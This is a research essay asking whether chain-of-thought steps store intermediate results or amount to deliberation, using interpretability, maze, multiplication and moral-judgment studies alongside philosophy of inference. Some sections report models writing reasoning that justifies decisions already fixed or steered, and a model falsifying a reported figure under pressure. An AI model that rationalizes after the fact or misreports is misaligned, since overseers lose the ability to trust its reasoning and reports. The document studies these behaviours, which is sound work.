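Here θ is the model's level on each ability, b is how much of that ability the question requires, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is determining whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. The second is determining whether a goal or action can ever be reached, and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Reasoning and larger models each improved the first ability but barely changed the second. Explicit prompts about reachable goals had no consistent effect, and neither did files in which the model could list visited states and dead ends.

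These results fit the narrow account well, since the steps helped with updating a state but hardly helped with surveying the possibilities. But the storage account doesn't fully explain them, because a complete search also produces results worth storing, and the models could have written those down too. The two-ability model predicted unseen answers only slightly better than a single-ability model (86.1% against 84.7%), and the study didn't include the largest models.

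Other evidence suggests that the quality of a plan matters, even when having a model write its own plan adds little. According to *Plan Then Action* (2025), poor plans can lower a model's accuracy, while plans from a stronger model consistently raise it. Every model in Sprague and colleagues' experiment used its own plans, so the small effect of planning may be partly due to the quality of those plans. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models leave out fewer steps when asked to write a plan in ordinary language before writing the solution.

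Training may also change which stage limits a model. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models first learn to execute reliably and are then limited by strategic planning. If so, the prompted models of 2024 may have gained mainly in execution because that was still their weaker stage. Planning sentences also seem to influence what reasoning models write next.

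*Explore-Execute Chain* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing planning on questions without a formal system. The researchers trained a model to draft a short plan and then follow it, and adapted the model to medicine by training only the planning stage. Accuracy on medical benchmarks rose by up to 14.5%, with 3.5% of the tokens that ordinary fine-tuning uses. Part of that improvement could be recall, because the plans may have taught the model medical facts as well as better approaches.

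## Deleting, changing and tracing the written steps

Giving a model a plan or a solver replaces a whole stage of its work. Researchers can also edit the written steps themselves. They delete words, change a number or cut the text short, and then see what happens to the answer. These tests can measure two things. Influence is how far the text changes the answer, and improvement is how far it makes the answer more accurate. Suppose that writing steps turns a share a of the answers from wrong to right, a share b from right to wrong, and a share c from one wrong answer to another. Then

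influence = a + b + c

improvement = a − b

The written steps can strongly influence a model's answers and still produce only a small gain in accuracy. The storage account needs evidence of both influence and gain, and it also requires that the stored values cause the change in the answer.

### Long multiplication without the words

Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on two tasks, usually with 90,000 examples for each problem size. One was long multiplication, and the other was finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top left corner to the bottom right.

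The best total for a cell is its own number plus the larger of the best totals for the cells above it and to its left. If the first row starts 15, 5, 59 and the second starts 41, 61, 7, the model's written steps contain only the intermediate results, 15, 20, 79 and then 56, 117, 124. The 117 is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56.

Zhu and colleagues shortened the written multiplication steps by removing everything except the results and the expressions they belong to. A line such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". A model trained on the shortened text did about as well as one trained on the full text, and sometimes better. The researchers conclude that the central function of chain-of-thought is to store intermediate results.

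This test can't support such a general conclusion because its steps always followed the same format. The position of a number already showed whether it was a digit or a carry, so the words added no information. In an ordinary word problem, a sentence such as "so the true number must be smaller than 48" contains information that its position doesn't provide.

The researchers then replaced some of the written numbers with vectors, which the model produced and read back much as it would a token. Each decimal digit takes ten slots, one of which is set to 1. A vector of 20 slots can hold one digit and its carry, and one of 50 slots can hold a grid total of up to five digits. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, and it rose for two five-digit numbers. Accuracy fell by 9% on grids of four rows and five columns. Intermediate results therefore don't have to be in readable text, although the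 partial products in the multiplication task stayed in ordinary digits.

The model could leave out only a limited number of results. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, the model had to produce nine vectors instead of 25, and each one took up to three rounds of comparing and adding. To check whether the model had worked out the next vector, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from the hidden states. The probe succeeded for totals of one or two digits but almost always failed for larger ones. The storage account predicts such a limit, because the model can do only so much work between one stored value and the next.

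### Changing one number

To test directly whether the written steps influence the result, Zhu and colleagues had the trained model multiply two four-digit numbers. They replaced one number in its steps with a random one of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The test succeeded if the model's result matched what a program would calculate from the altered number. In one case, they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4.

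| Step | Original | With the carry changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 plus the carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 plus the carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 plus the carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471, so it used the false carry even though it could still have recalculated 3 × 7. On multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 such changes (74%) succeeded. The success rate was considerably higher on the grid task.

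About half of the 2,616 failures were shortcuts, mostly in multiplications by 0 or 1. In one, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the final product didn't, apparently because the model copied 7967 and added the zeros. The product therefore didn't depend on the intermediate digits, even though they looked like stored results.

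In another 767 failures, the model added up the partial products wrongly, and in 496 a partial product didn't match the digits written above it. The model was almost always right when nobody altered its steps, so the alterations probably caused these errors, perhaps because a false number conflicted with others still in the text.

Changing the written steps shows that they influence the answer, but not that they improve it, since a successful change makes the answer wrong. The evidence that they improve it is that the same model failed completely on large numbers when it answered directly. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model used its steps for storage. But Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that require many calculations, each depending on earlier ones, and trained the model on one fixed procedure for each task. They acknowledge that they tested only one model on two artificial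 tasks, and that intermediate results are hard to identify in ordinary problem sets such as GSM8K. The experiment shows what the steps do when a task needs storage, but it doesn't show how many tasks need it.

### Neurons that follow the state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the tracked state in the model's neurons. They trained small GPT-2-style models on three tasks with 60 possible states each. The easiest was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60. The hardest was the dancers' problem, limited to arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.

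Models that wrote down the state after each update solved all three tasks almost perfectly at every length tested. Models given pause tokens, a kind of filler, failed on longer sequences. Models that wrote states also succeeded on sequences that mixed all kinds of update after being trained on sequences that used only one kind. This suggests that they were reading the written states and hadn't just learned a pattern in the input.

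The model computed the next state mostly in its last few layers. Sixty different pairs of previous state and update lead to each state, and many neurons in these layers responded mainly to the pairs that led to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons they classified in the last layer to a state this way, and about 15% matched without error.

They then compared the neurons that were active in two different problems. If N and N′ are the two sets of active neurons, their overlap is

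|N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

which is the number of neurons active in both problems divided by the number active in at least one. The overlap was close to 1 when both problems led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. Two lists of swaps that leave the dancers in the same arrangement therefore look almost identical to these layers, however different the lists are. A finite automaton likewise keeps only the current state.

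False states in the text had little effect as long as the most recent state was correct. When the most recent state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017, about chance level for 60 states. The researchers then trained the model on text in which the most recent state was sometimes false, and accuracy with a false state rose to 0.896. A probe could read the true previous state from the model's hidden layers even though the text gave a different one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieved the true state from the hidden states at an earlier position.

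How much a model relies on its written steps therefore depends on its training as well as on the task. The retrained model still stored the state, but it no longer had to rely on the written copy.

These models also hadn't learned a fully general procedure. Every update works the same way, but after training on sequences of up to 20 updates, the models were 99% accurate at 20 updates, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and 0% at 30. And because they did nothing except track states, we can't infer from them whether a large general model tracks states when it answers a question about law or morals.

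### Cutting the steps short

On ordinary questions, the written steps influence the answer much more in some tasks than in others. Besides cutting the reasoning short, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into it. In their illustration, the steps for 5! (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) give the product as 100 instead of 120, and the model answers 100. Answers were most sensitive to these changes on LogiQA and on the algebra problems of AQuA, and least sensitive on two sets of science questions that mostly test knowledge. Rewording the steps made little difference, so the gain didn't seem to depend on the exact phrasing.

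Larger models relied less on their steps in most of these tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that this finding came from one model family. It also suggests that low reliance may partly reflect high accuracy, since a model that can answer correctly without the steps is likely to give the same answer when they are deleted or changed.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, mainly on tasks where earlier models had gained little. They compared each model's answers before and after it wrote its steps. They tested three prompted models, two reasoning models and three distilled models, which had learned to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. The last column of the table averages the gains they report on nine sets of questions.

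| Type of model | Influence: answers changed | Improvement: average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 25% | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | 24% | 13.6 |
| Distilled | 65% | 29.8 |

Prompted and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but only the reasoning models became much more accurate. For every 100 questions, the reasoning models must have corrected at least 13 or 14 wrong answers and changed at most about five right answers to wrong ones. The prompted models made about as many new mistakes as corrections.

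Much of the reasoning models' improvement came from the logic games in the law school test. Without these games, their average gain falls to 8.4 points. Qwen3-32B rose from 32% to 89% on the games and QwQ-32B from 40% to 93%. The prompted models of 2024 had gained almost nothing on them. Solving a logic game requires keeping track of a partly filled schedule, so the storage account predicts a large gain. On everyday commonsense questions, one model lost a point and the other gained three.

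Both reasoning models gained six points on the test's questions about ordinary arguments, from 85% to 91% and from 86% to 92%, which removed about two fifths of their errors. The deliberation account predicts a gain here. The gain is small in points partly because the models had little room to improve.

The distilled models' large gains partly reflect how poorly they answer without steps. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% on the commonsense questions when it answered directly, about chance for five options, and 86% after writing steps. The related prompted model Qwen2.5-32B scored 87% without any steps. The distilled model seems to have lost the ability to answer these questions directly, perhaps because its training always put long reasoning before the answer. Its steps strongly influenced its answers and greatly improved its accuracy, even though the task doesn't require them.

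Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked each model's confidence in its final answer as the steps progressed. For most tasks, confidence hardly changed in the prompted models. In the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, frequently on the last step. The researchers take this late jump as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but the last step may simply have stated the answer.

A flat line is also ambiguous, because it may reflect how sure the model already was of its answer. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models mostly give the same answer with and without steps when they already held a strong belief. Steps might have more influence on a question where the model is unsure.

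### Answers that appear before the reasoning

On easy questions, researchers can often read the answer from a model's hidden states long before it appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared three ways of finding the answer partway through the reasoning: a probe of the model's hidden states, forcing the model to answer at once, and a monitor that read only the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together.

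The study calls the early reasoning on easy questions performative, meaning that the text seems to work towards an answer the model already has. It measures this by dividing the reasoning into 5% segments and comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise in each. If both rise at the same rate, the model is probably working out the answer as it writes. If only the monitor's accuracy rises, the text is revealing an answer the model already had.

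This seems to conflict with the large gains that Gekhman and colleagues found for recalling single facts. But their questions were open-ended, and MMLU's multiple-choice format probably makes recall easier.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) also found early decisions, in this case about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the model's decision with high confidence before the reasoning began, in some cases before the first token. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models often then wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

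These results count against the deliberation account for this kind of choice, since the model wrote its reasons after forming the preference they appeared to support. The evidence is weaker where the push changed only 7% of decisions. There, either the probe's signal had little to do with the decision, or something else, possibly the written reasoning, outweighed it.

An answer that a probe can read early may also be only a first guess that later steps could still overturn. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction between a signal for the final answer and a signal that the model is about to write an answer. To show that the steps have no influence, researchers have to change them and find that the answer stays the same.

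### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that sentences that plan or reconsider can have more influence in long mathematical reasoning than sentences that calculate. They used a 14-billion-parameter distilled model and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. About a third of the sentences calculated, 15.5% set out a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step.

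The result depends on how one measures influence. When the researchers forced the model to answer just before and just after each sentence, calculations changed the answers most. They then deleted a sentence and let the model write the rest of the solution again, 100 times. They kept only the attempts where the replacement meant something different, and compared the final answers with those from attempts that kept the original sentence:

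importance = D(p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A))

S is the original sentence, and T is a replacement with a different meaning. A is the final answer with S, and A′ is the final answer without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ. By this measure, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had the most influence. A second distilled model, with 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

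In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20. But 6 in binary is 110, so the leading digit needs only three, and the correct answer is 19. The model's chance of success fell steadily until its 13th sentence, where it switched to converting the number to decimal. From then on it usually got the right answer. Forcing an answer at that point would not have shown how much this sentence mattered, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

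The storage account can explain why deleting a calculation has little effect. If someone deletes "38 × 7 = 266", the model can work out 266 again a sentence or two later. A low score therefore means the line was predictable, and the answer may still have needed its value. But the account doesn't explain why the decision to convert a number to decimal mattered so much, because that decision isn't an intermediate result. If we counted it as storage because it records what to do next, almost any useful sentence would count too.

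Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a model that look back at earlier text) that focus on a few sentences in the reasoning. These heads focused mainly on plans, doubts and checks, and very little on calculations. However, the researchers left out pairs of sentences fewer than four apart, and a model often uses the result of a calculation in the next line. Switching off 512 of these heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads lowered it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the difference between the two groups was too small to be meaningful.

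In the problem about binary digits, a stored value did affect sentences much further on. The model worked out that the number is 419,430 in decimal, and checked this value about 14 and 27 sentences later. When the researchers blocked attention to the sentence containing the value, those two checks were among the sentences most affected.

All of these measures concern influence, so a plan that leads the model to a wrong answer scores as highly as one that leads it to a right answer. Half of the solutions were wrong. The researchers also picked problems where the model was unsure, and where the choice of method can matter more than it does in long multiplication. The finding can therefore be consistent with the five-setting experiment, in which a written plan alone brought little improvement in mathematics. A plan can determine which calculations the model does and still be of little use until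 the model has written them out.

### Training on steps from another problem

Steps can also bring a large improvement when they contain no information about the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before the path, each model wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm. A* always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

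f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. The record lists each cell the algorithm considers or finishes with, along with these two numbers. A program can therefore check every line, which isn't possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

The researchers trained one model on correct records, one on paths alone, and one on shuffled records, which paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path after training on 500,000 mazes without loops.

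| Test mazes | Path alone | Correct record | Record from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the one with shuffled records scored 89.1% on mazes of the same kind, while the other scored 56.2%. The content of the records can't explain the improvement, because the shuffled records contained nothing about the maze they came with, so the model couldn't have learned to read useful results from them.

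The extra-computation account fits better. The model may use the positions in the record for hidden work on the actual maze, much as some models use filler text. Training another model with a meaningless string of the same length in place of the record would test this. The records may also help in some other way, such as by making training easier.

In this task, the model has less need to store intermediate results in the steps before its answer, because the answer is a long list of moves and the model can use the moves it has already written to choose the next one. The digits of a product such as 25,735,633 give it much less help of this kind. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Zhu and colleagues that a model trained only on correct steps used a false carry.

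The consistency of the records may explain this difference. In an experiment with a smaller training set, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the records. As the shuffled share grew, accuracy fell and then rose until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct records. Perhaps a model can learn to use records that are always right or to ignore records that are always irrelevant, but does worse when it can't tell which kind it has. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on false states likewise learned not to rely on the written state.

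A model trained on correct records also sometimes wrote an invalid record and still found a valid path. On the mazes with random walls, the record was invalid in about 19% of the model's successes. This is weaker evidence against storage, because a single wrong line makes the whole record invalid, and a mistake about a dead end that the path never enters needn't affect the answer.

The model reliably wrote longer records for harder mazes only when the mazes were like those in its training. On those mazes, ranking by record length and ranking by how much searching A* needed gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. On unfamiliar mazes, record length had almost nothing to do with how much searching A* needed.

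Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid paths widened the gap between the accuracy of the answers and the validity of the records. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on shuffled records of mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, and none of its records were valid.

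*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile such results with the idea that the written steps store information. It describes reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one pass to the next, and argues that their role in the computation can differ from what they mean to a reader. During reinforcement learning the model writes its own records, so it could learn to store information about the maze in a form that the checking program doesn't recognise. If it did, swapping records between mazes just before the model gives its path should lower its accuracy.

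## Whether the pattern counts against deliberation

The experiments on mazes, multiplication and mathematics problems mostly concern tasks with an exact answer. Together with the surveys, they suggest a broader argument against the deliberation account:

1. If written steps work as deliberation, they should improve answers wherever a question requires weighing considerations.
2. The gains are small on questions of that kind and large on tasks that require storing results.
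3. So written steps work as storage and not as deliberation.

Sprague and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the second step, but they don't draw this conclusion. They call the first step a common belief and think it arose because people tried chain-of-thought on more kinds of task and often saw small improvements. They then ask why only symbolic questions benefit if, in theory, any question could gain from deliberation.

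They leave open whether models could gain on other questions if taught particular ways of deliberating, such as eliminating multiple-choice options one at a time. The alternative they consider is that pre-training data impose a fundamental limit. If teaching would help, the small gains so far reflect a lack of skill, and the third step doesn't follow.

### What philosophers require

Whether written steps can be deliberation depends on what deliberation is. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as reasoning or inference, and their accounts differ greatly in what they require.

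In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome describes conscious reasoning as a rule-following operation on the contents of a person's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Suppose someone believes that platypuses lay eggs, and that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. The person reasons if they apply a rule to these two beliefs and derive the belief that platypuses are not mammals. They don't have to be able to state the rule, and it can be a bad one. Broome calls the operation computational or algorithmic, but he means an operation on meanings, not on the symbols that represent them.

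Practical reasoning works the same way but ends in an intention. Someone who intends to go to a conference and believes that this requires registering in advance derives the intention to register. The rule has to distinguish beliefs from intentions, because the same content can lead to different conclusions depending on whether it is believed or intended.

A person multiplying 38 by 47 on paper fits this account well, because they apply a rule to their beliefs about the partial products and derive a belief about the total. Someone who moved digits around by rote, without thinking of them as numbers, would be operating only on symbols.

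Weighing options in writing fits Broome's account less easily, because the person needs a rule that leads from several competing considerations to one intention. Broome has no doubt that rationality requires people to intend what they believe is the best means to an end, but he says he doesn't know how to state this requirement accurately. If the weighing ends only in the belief that one option is better, it is theoretical reasoning, like the multiplication. Most benchmark questions require only such a belief.

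In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) adds a requirement he calls the Taking Condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. He imagines a habitual depressive for whom the thought that he is having fun routinely and directly causes the thought that there is much suffering in the world. The man isn't inferring anything, because he doesn't take his own fun to be evidence of suffering.

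The condition also explains why thinkers need intermediate steps. The basic axioms of arithmetic entail Fermat's Last Theorem, but Boghossian argues that no ordinary person could infer the theorem directly from them, because without the proof they couldn't see that the axioms support it. Similarly, many people can't see at once that 38 × 47 is 1,786. They need working in which they can see that each line follows from earlier ones, so storing results is part of what makes the inference possible for them.

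A language model's written steps do much worse by this standard. Boghossian discusses what Broome calls the jogging model, in which a person says the premises to themselves and leaves automatic processes to produce the conclusion. Boghossian thinks this may describe quick, automatic thinking but not reasoning that a person actively does. A language model's steps look a lot like the jogging model, since the premises are in the text and a forward pass produces what comes next. The language model can write another line to check the result, but a forward pass produces that line too.

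It also would not be enough for the model to cite the right reasons when asked. Boghossian rejects the proposal that something is a person's reason if they would offer it when questioned. A reason must have helped cause the conclusion, and a later statement can only be evidence that it did. This matters for models because, in the tool-use experiments, they often wrote reasons for a decision that researchers had pushed them into.

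In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) is interested in a notion of inference that applies only to thinkers whom we hold responsible for reasoning well or badly. This excludes machines because, he says, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible instead. By this standard, a model would not be inferring when it writes out a multiplication or a weighing of options. A 30-point gain on moral questions wouldn't change that, so the pattern of gains is no evidence either way.

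Other philosophers set a lower standard. Wright (2012) recommends dropping the Taking Condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge that people gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker form of it. They hold that inference is at its core a transition between language-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture, and that such a transition is enough for implicit taking. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) objects that philosophical accounts of inference don't match successful scientific practice, in which researchers attribute inferences to much more than reflective human thinkers. On the weaker accounts, a model's multiplication and its weighing of options could both count as inference if the model has the right kind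 of representations.

None of these accounts includes weighing options in writing but excludes written multiplication. The argument against deliberation depends on that distinction, because gains in mathematics are evidence of something other than deliberation only if written calculation doesn't count as deliberation. The working definition used so far does make the distinction, which is a reasonable way to separate two hypotheses about language models but doesn't follow from a general theory of reasoning.

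### Whether deliberation should help everywhere

Another philosophical view undermines the first step. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. If they could act for a reason only by deliberating first, each act of deliberation would need an earlier one, and the series would never end. So people must be able to respond to reasons without deliberating. On this view, deliberation is a valuable tool for difficult situations, but its benefits are modest and intermittent. Multiplying on paper could count as using this tool, because it helps a person respond correctly to facts they couldn't otherwise take in. Weighing options in writing would count too, but no one should expect it to help with every question that involves reasons.

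Deliberation may not help with commonsense quizzes. A person asked where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water will probably think of a waterfall at once. Boghossian, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, lists intuitive verdicts on thought experiments as an example of automatic thinking. If people answer commonsense questions well without deliberating, a model that deliberated like a person would gain little from deliberating on them.

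People do think at length about contracts, legal arguments and essays, and the evidence on these is more mixed than the second step suggests. The prompted models of 2024 gained only two points on average on soft reasoning, but the two later reasoning models tested on law school arguments each gained six. In the conference survey by Sprague and colleagues, one study found that chain-of-thought greatly improved judgments of dialogue quality, while others found no improvement in essay scoring. The dialogue data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check why the results differ.

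A missing gain can also mean that the model deliberated badly. Someone choosing between two jobs can deliberate and still choose worse than they would have on instinct, for example by giving the commute far too much weight. Accuracy measures only whether the steps improved the answers, and in the tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, prompted models changed a quarter of their answers but gained almost no accuracy. Developers trained reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, so the models may also have had little practice in deliberating well about anything else.

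If good results show deliberation and bad results show poor deliberation, as this reply implies, no result could count against the account. It needs evidence other than accuracy, such as a model changing its answer when someone adds a relevant consideration but not when they add an irrelevant one. The economics exam provides one such test, in which a red herring hurt the performance of models that reason by default as much as that of the others.

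The choice of tasks may also have hidden some gains. Benchmark makers need answers that people agree on, so they tend to leave out questions on which thoughtful people disagree, and those are the questions with the most to weigh. This objection weakens the second step, because it implies that the surveys hardly tested deliberation. But it isn't evidence that models would have gained on the omitted questions, and without agreed answers it isn't clear what would count as a gain.

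### Storing considerations and weighing them

Written steps can be both storage and deliberation, because deliberating also requires keeping considerations available, whether in the head or on paper. The third step is therefore wrong to treat them as storage only.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. If they are right, text outside the head can be part of a person's thinking, and we can't deny that a model's text is part of its deliberation just because the model keeps a consideration there.

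Many philosophers reject this view of Otto, and the view concerns a person who already has a mind. But the objection to the third step depends only on deliberation using stored considerations, whether or not we count the store as part of the mind.

Still, steps that store information show deliberation only if they also compare the considerations in a way that affects the choice. A shopping list, for example, stores items without comparing them. The apartment task in the study by Liu and colleagues comes close to showing such a comparison. The models that added up written scores were weighing options by storing intermediate results, so their gain on the clearest choices fits both the storage and deliberation accounts.

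The division of tasks in the second step also has the opposite problem, because mathematics involves choices about what to do. In the problem about the binary digits of a base-16 number, the model's success depended on its decision to convert the number to decimal. By Broome's standard, such a decision would be practical reasoning if the model could form intentions. Reasoning models also try, check and abandon approaches, mostly on the mathematics problems where their gains are largest. Some of the gain on the "storage" tasks might therefore come from deliberating about methods.

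The evidence for deliberation about methods is limited. A program can abandon a failed approach without comparing methods, by following a rule to try the next one whenever a check fails. On grade-school problems, a written plan added little by itself. Deliberation is more likely to matter in harder problems, where several approaches look promising and most fail.

### Two moral questions at once

Moral and practical decisions are a more direct test, because people often deliberate about them and there is usually little to calculate. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios, one of the outliers in the conference survey, the model has to say in which of two situations the main character does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The four options are both, neither, only the first and only the second.

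Sprague and colleagues describe the task as essentially a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. With chain-of-thought, a model can write down its verdict on each situation before it looks for the matching option, so it could score higher without judging either situation any better.

The word "clearly" also matters, because there is little to weigh when a character plainly does something wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about one situation at a time, which would remove the need to combine verdicts. Any gain that remained would have to come from better judgement of the situation.

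### Verdicts with reasoning on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. The scenarios included trolley problems, cases involving loyalty or fairness, and current issues such as predictive policing and the allocation of care in a pandemic. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The prompt asked for the verdict first and then a short explanation, so with reasoning off the models were close to answering directly.

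| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Ethical framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The last column shows how often the model changed its own label for the kind of ethics it had applied, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties). Madur concludes that reasoning changes this label more often than the verdict. That would suggest the reasoning steps supply new justifications for decisions the models would have made anyway.

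But the labels were also less stable within a single mode. Across the three repeated answers, a model's label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and its verdict on 0 to 7. Ordinary variation could therefore explain much of the difference between the last two columns and some of the changed verdicts. Claude's result is also weak evidence about deliberation, because 33 tokens leave room for only a sentence or two. Gemini wrote far more and changed just as few verdicts, though its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning.

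With reasoning off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. On those scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models gave the same verdict. With reasoning on, the average rose to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Deliberation might have this effect if it helped the models notice considerations they had missed.

A simpler explanation is that some of the models' original disagreement on these scenarios was probably chance. Madur picked the scenarios because the models disagreed on them with reasoning off, so a second run would tend to show more agreement even if nothing had changed. Over the full set, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the models must have agreed less on some of the other scenarios. The improvement on the disputed scenarios is also not statistically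 significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

A model can make mistakes even on moral questions that have no agreed answer, by treating like cases differently. Madur tested this with ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality, religion or occupation. With reasoning off, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten and GPT-5.5 on two. With reasoning on, each was inconsistent on one. No model became less consistent on this test, which would fit with the steps helping models ignore irrelevant details. But the numbers are tiny, and when Madur only changed the wording of ten other scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each went from no inconsistent verdicts with reasoning off to one with it on.

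*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how models justify their answers to moral dilemmas. In some models, the justification systematically did not match the chosen action, and the mismatch persisted across model sizes and ways of prompting. In those cases, the text looks like deliberation, but the considerations it states probably didn't determine the choice. The paper also treats the models' nearly identical reasoning about very different dilemmas as a bad sign. That is weaker evidence, since a person with firm principles might reason the same way.

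### Acting against one's own judgement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether small open models act on their own moral judgements. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency room wait. The average was 38 minutes, but the hospital receives a bonus if it is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. In one conversation the model is asked which option Dana should choose, and in another it is told that it is Dana and must choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that she should report the true figure, but when it played Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

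In the scenarios used for this comparison, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged to be wrong about one time in five. It reasoned in writing before making the judgement but chose the action with a single letter and no text before it, so the written reasoning could explain part of the difference. But the model contradicted itself less often in matching scenarios that had the same difference in format without the bonus or other pressure, so the pressure also had an effect.

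Reblitz-Richardson then had OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which showed the same kind of gap, reason about what was at stake before acting. Both chose the wrong action less often than when they first did an unrelated task of the same length. The control makes this one of the better results for the deliberation account, because it shows that extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The scenarios also involve no long calculation whose results the model would need to store. Writing about the stakes might still help without the model comparing anything, by acting as a cue, much as related facts help a model recall an answer.

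A further test suggests that the models were mostly applying a rule. Its scenarios included a written rule that required approval before acting, but following the rule would harm someone who wasn't present. If the models were weighing the rule against the harm, reasoning should have moved them towards the rule less strongly than before, or away from it. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule, and the effect was not detectably weaker. It also moved a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards the rule.

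In Llama-3.1, by contrast, reasoning shifted choices away from breaking the rule and towards contacting the person who could approve the action, and the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios. That looks more like weighing options, although Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the comparison uses two different sets of scenarios. A good deliberator also might not break an approval rule to prevent harm, especially if it could ask the approver first.

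In its 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment*, OpenAI describes teaching reasoning models the text of its safety policies and training them to work out how the policies apply before they answer. OpenAI reported that the models resisted more attempts to get harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. If they had only become more cautious, they would have refused more requests of both kinds, so the result suggests that they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

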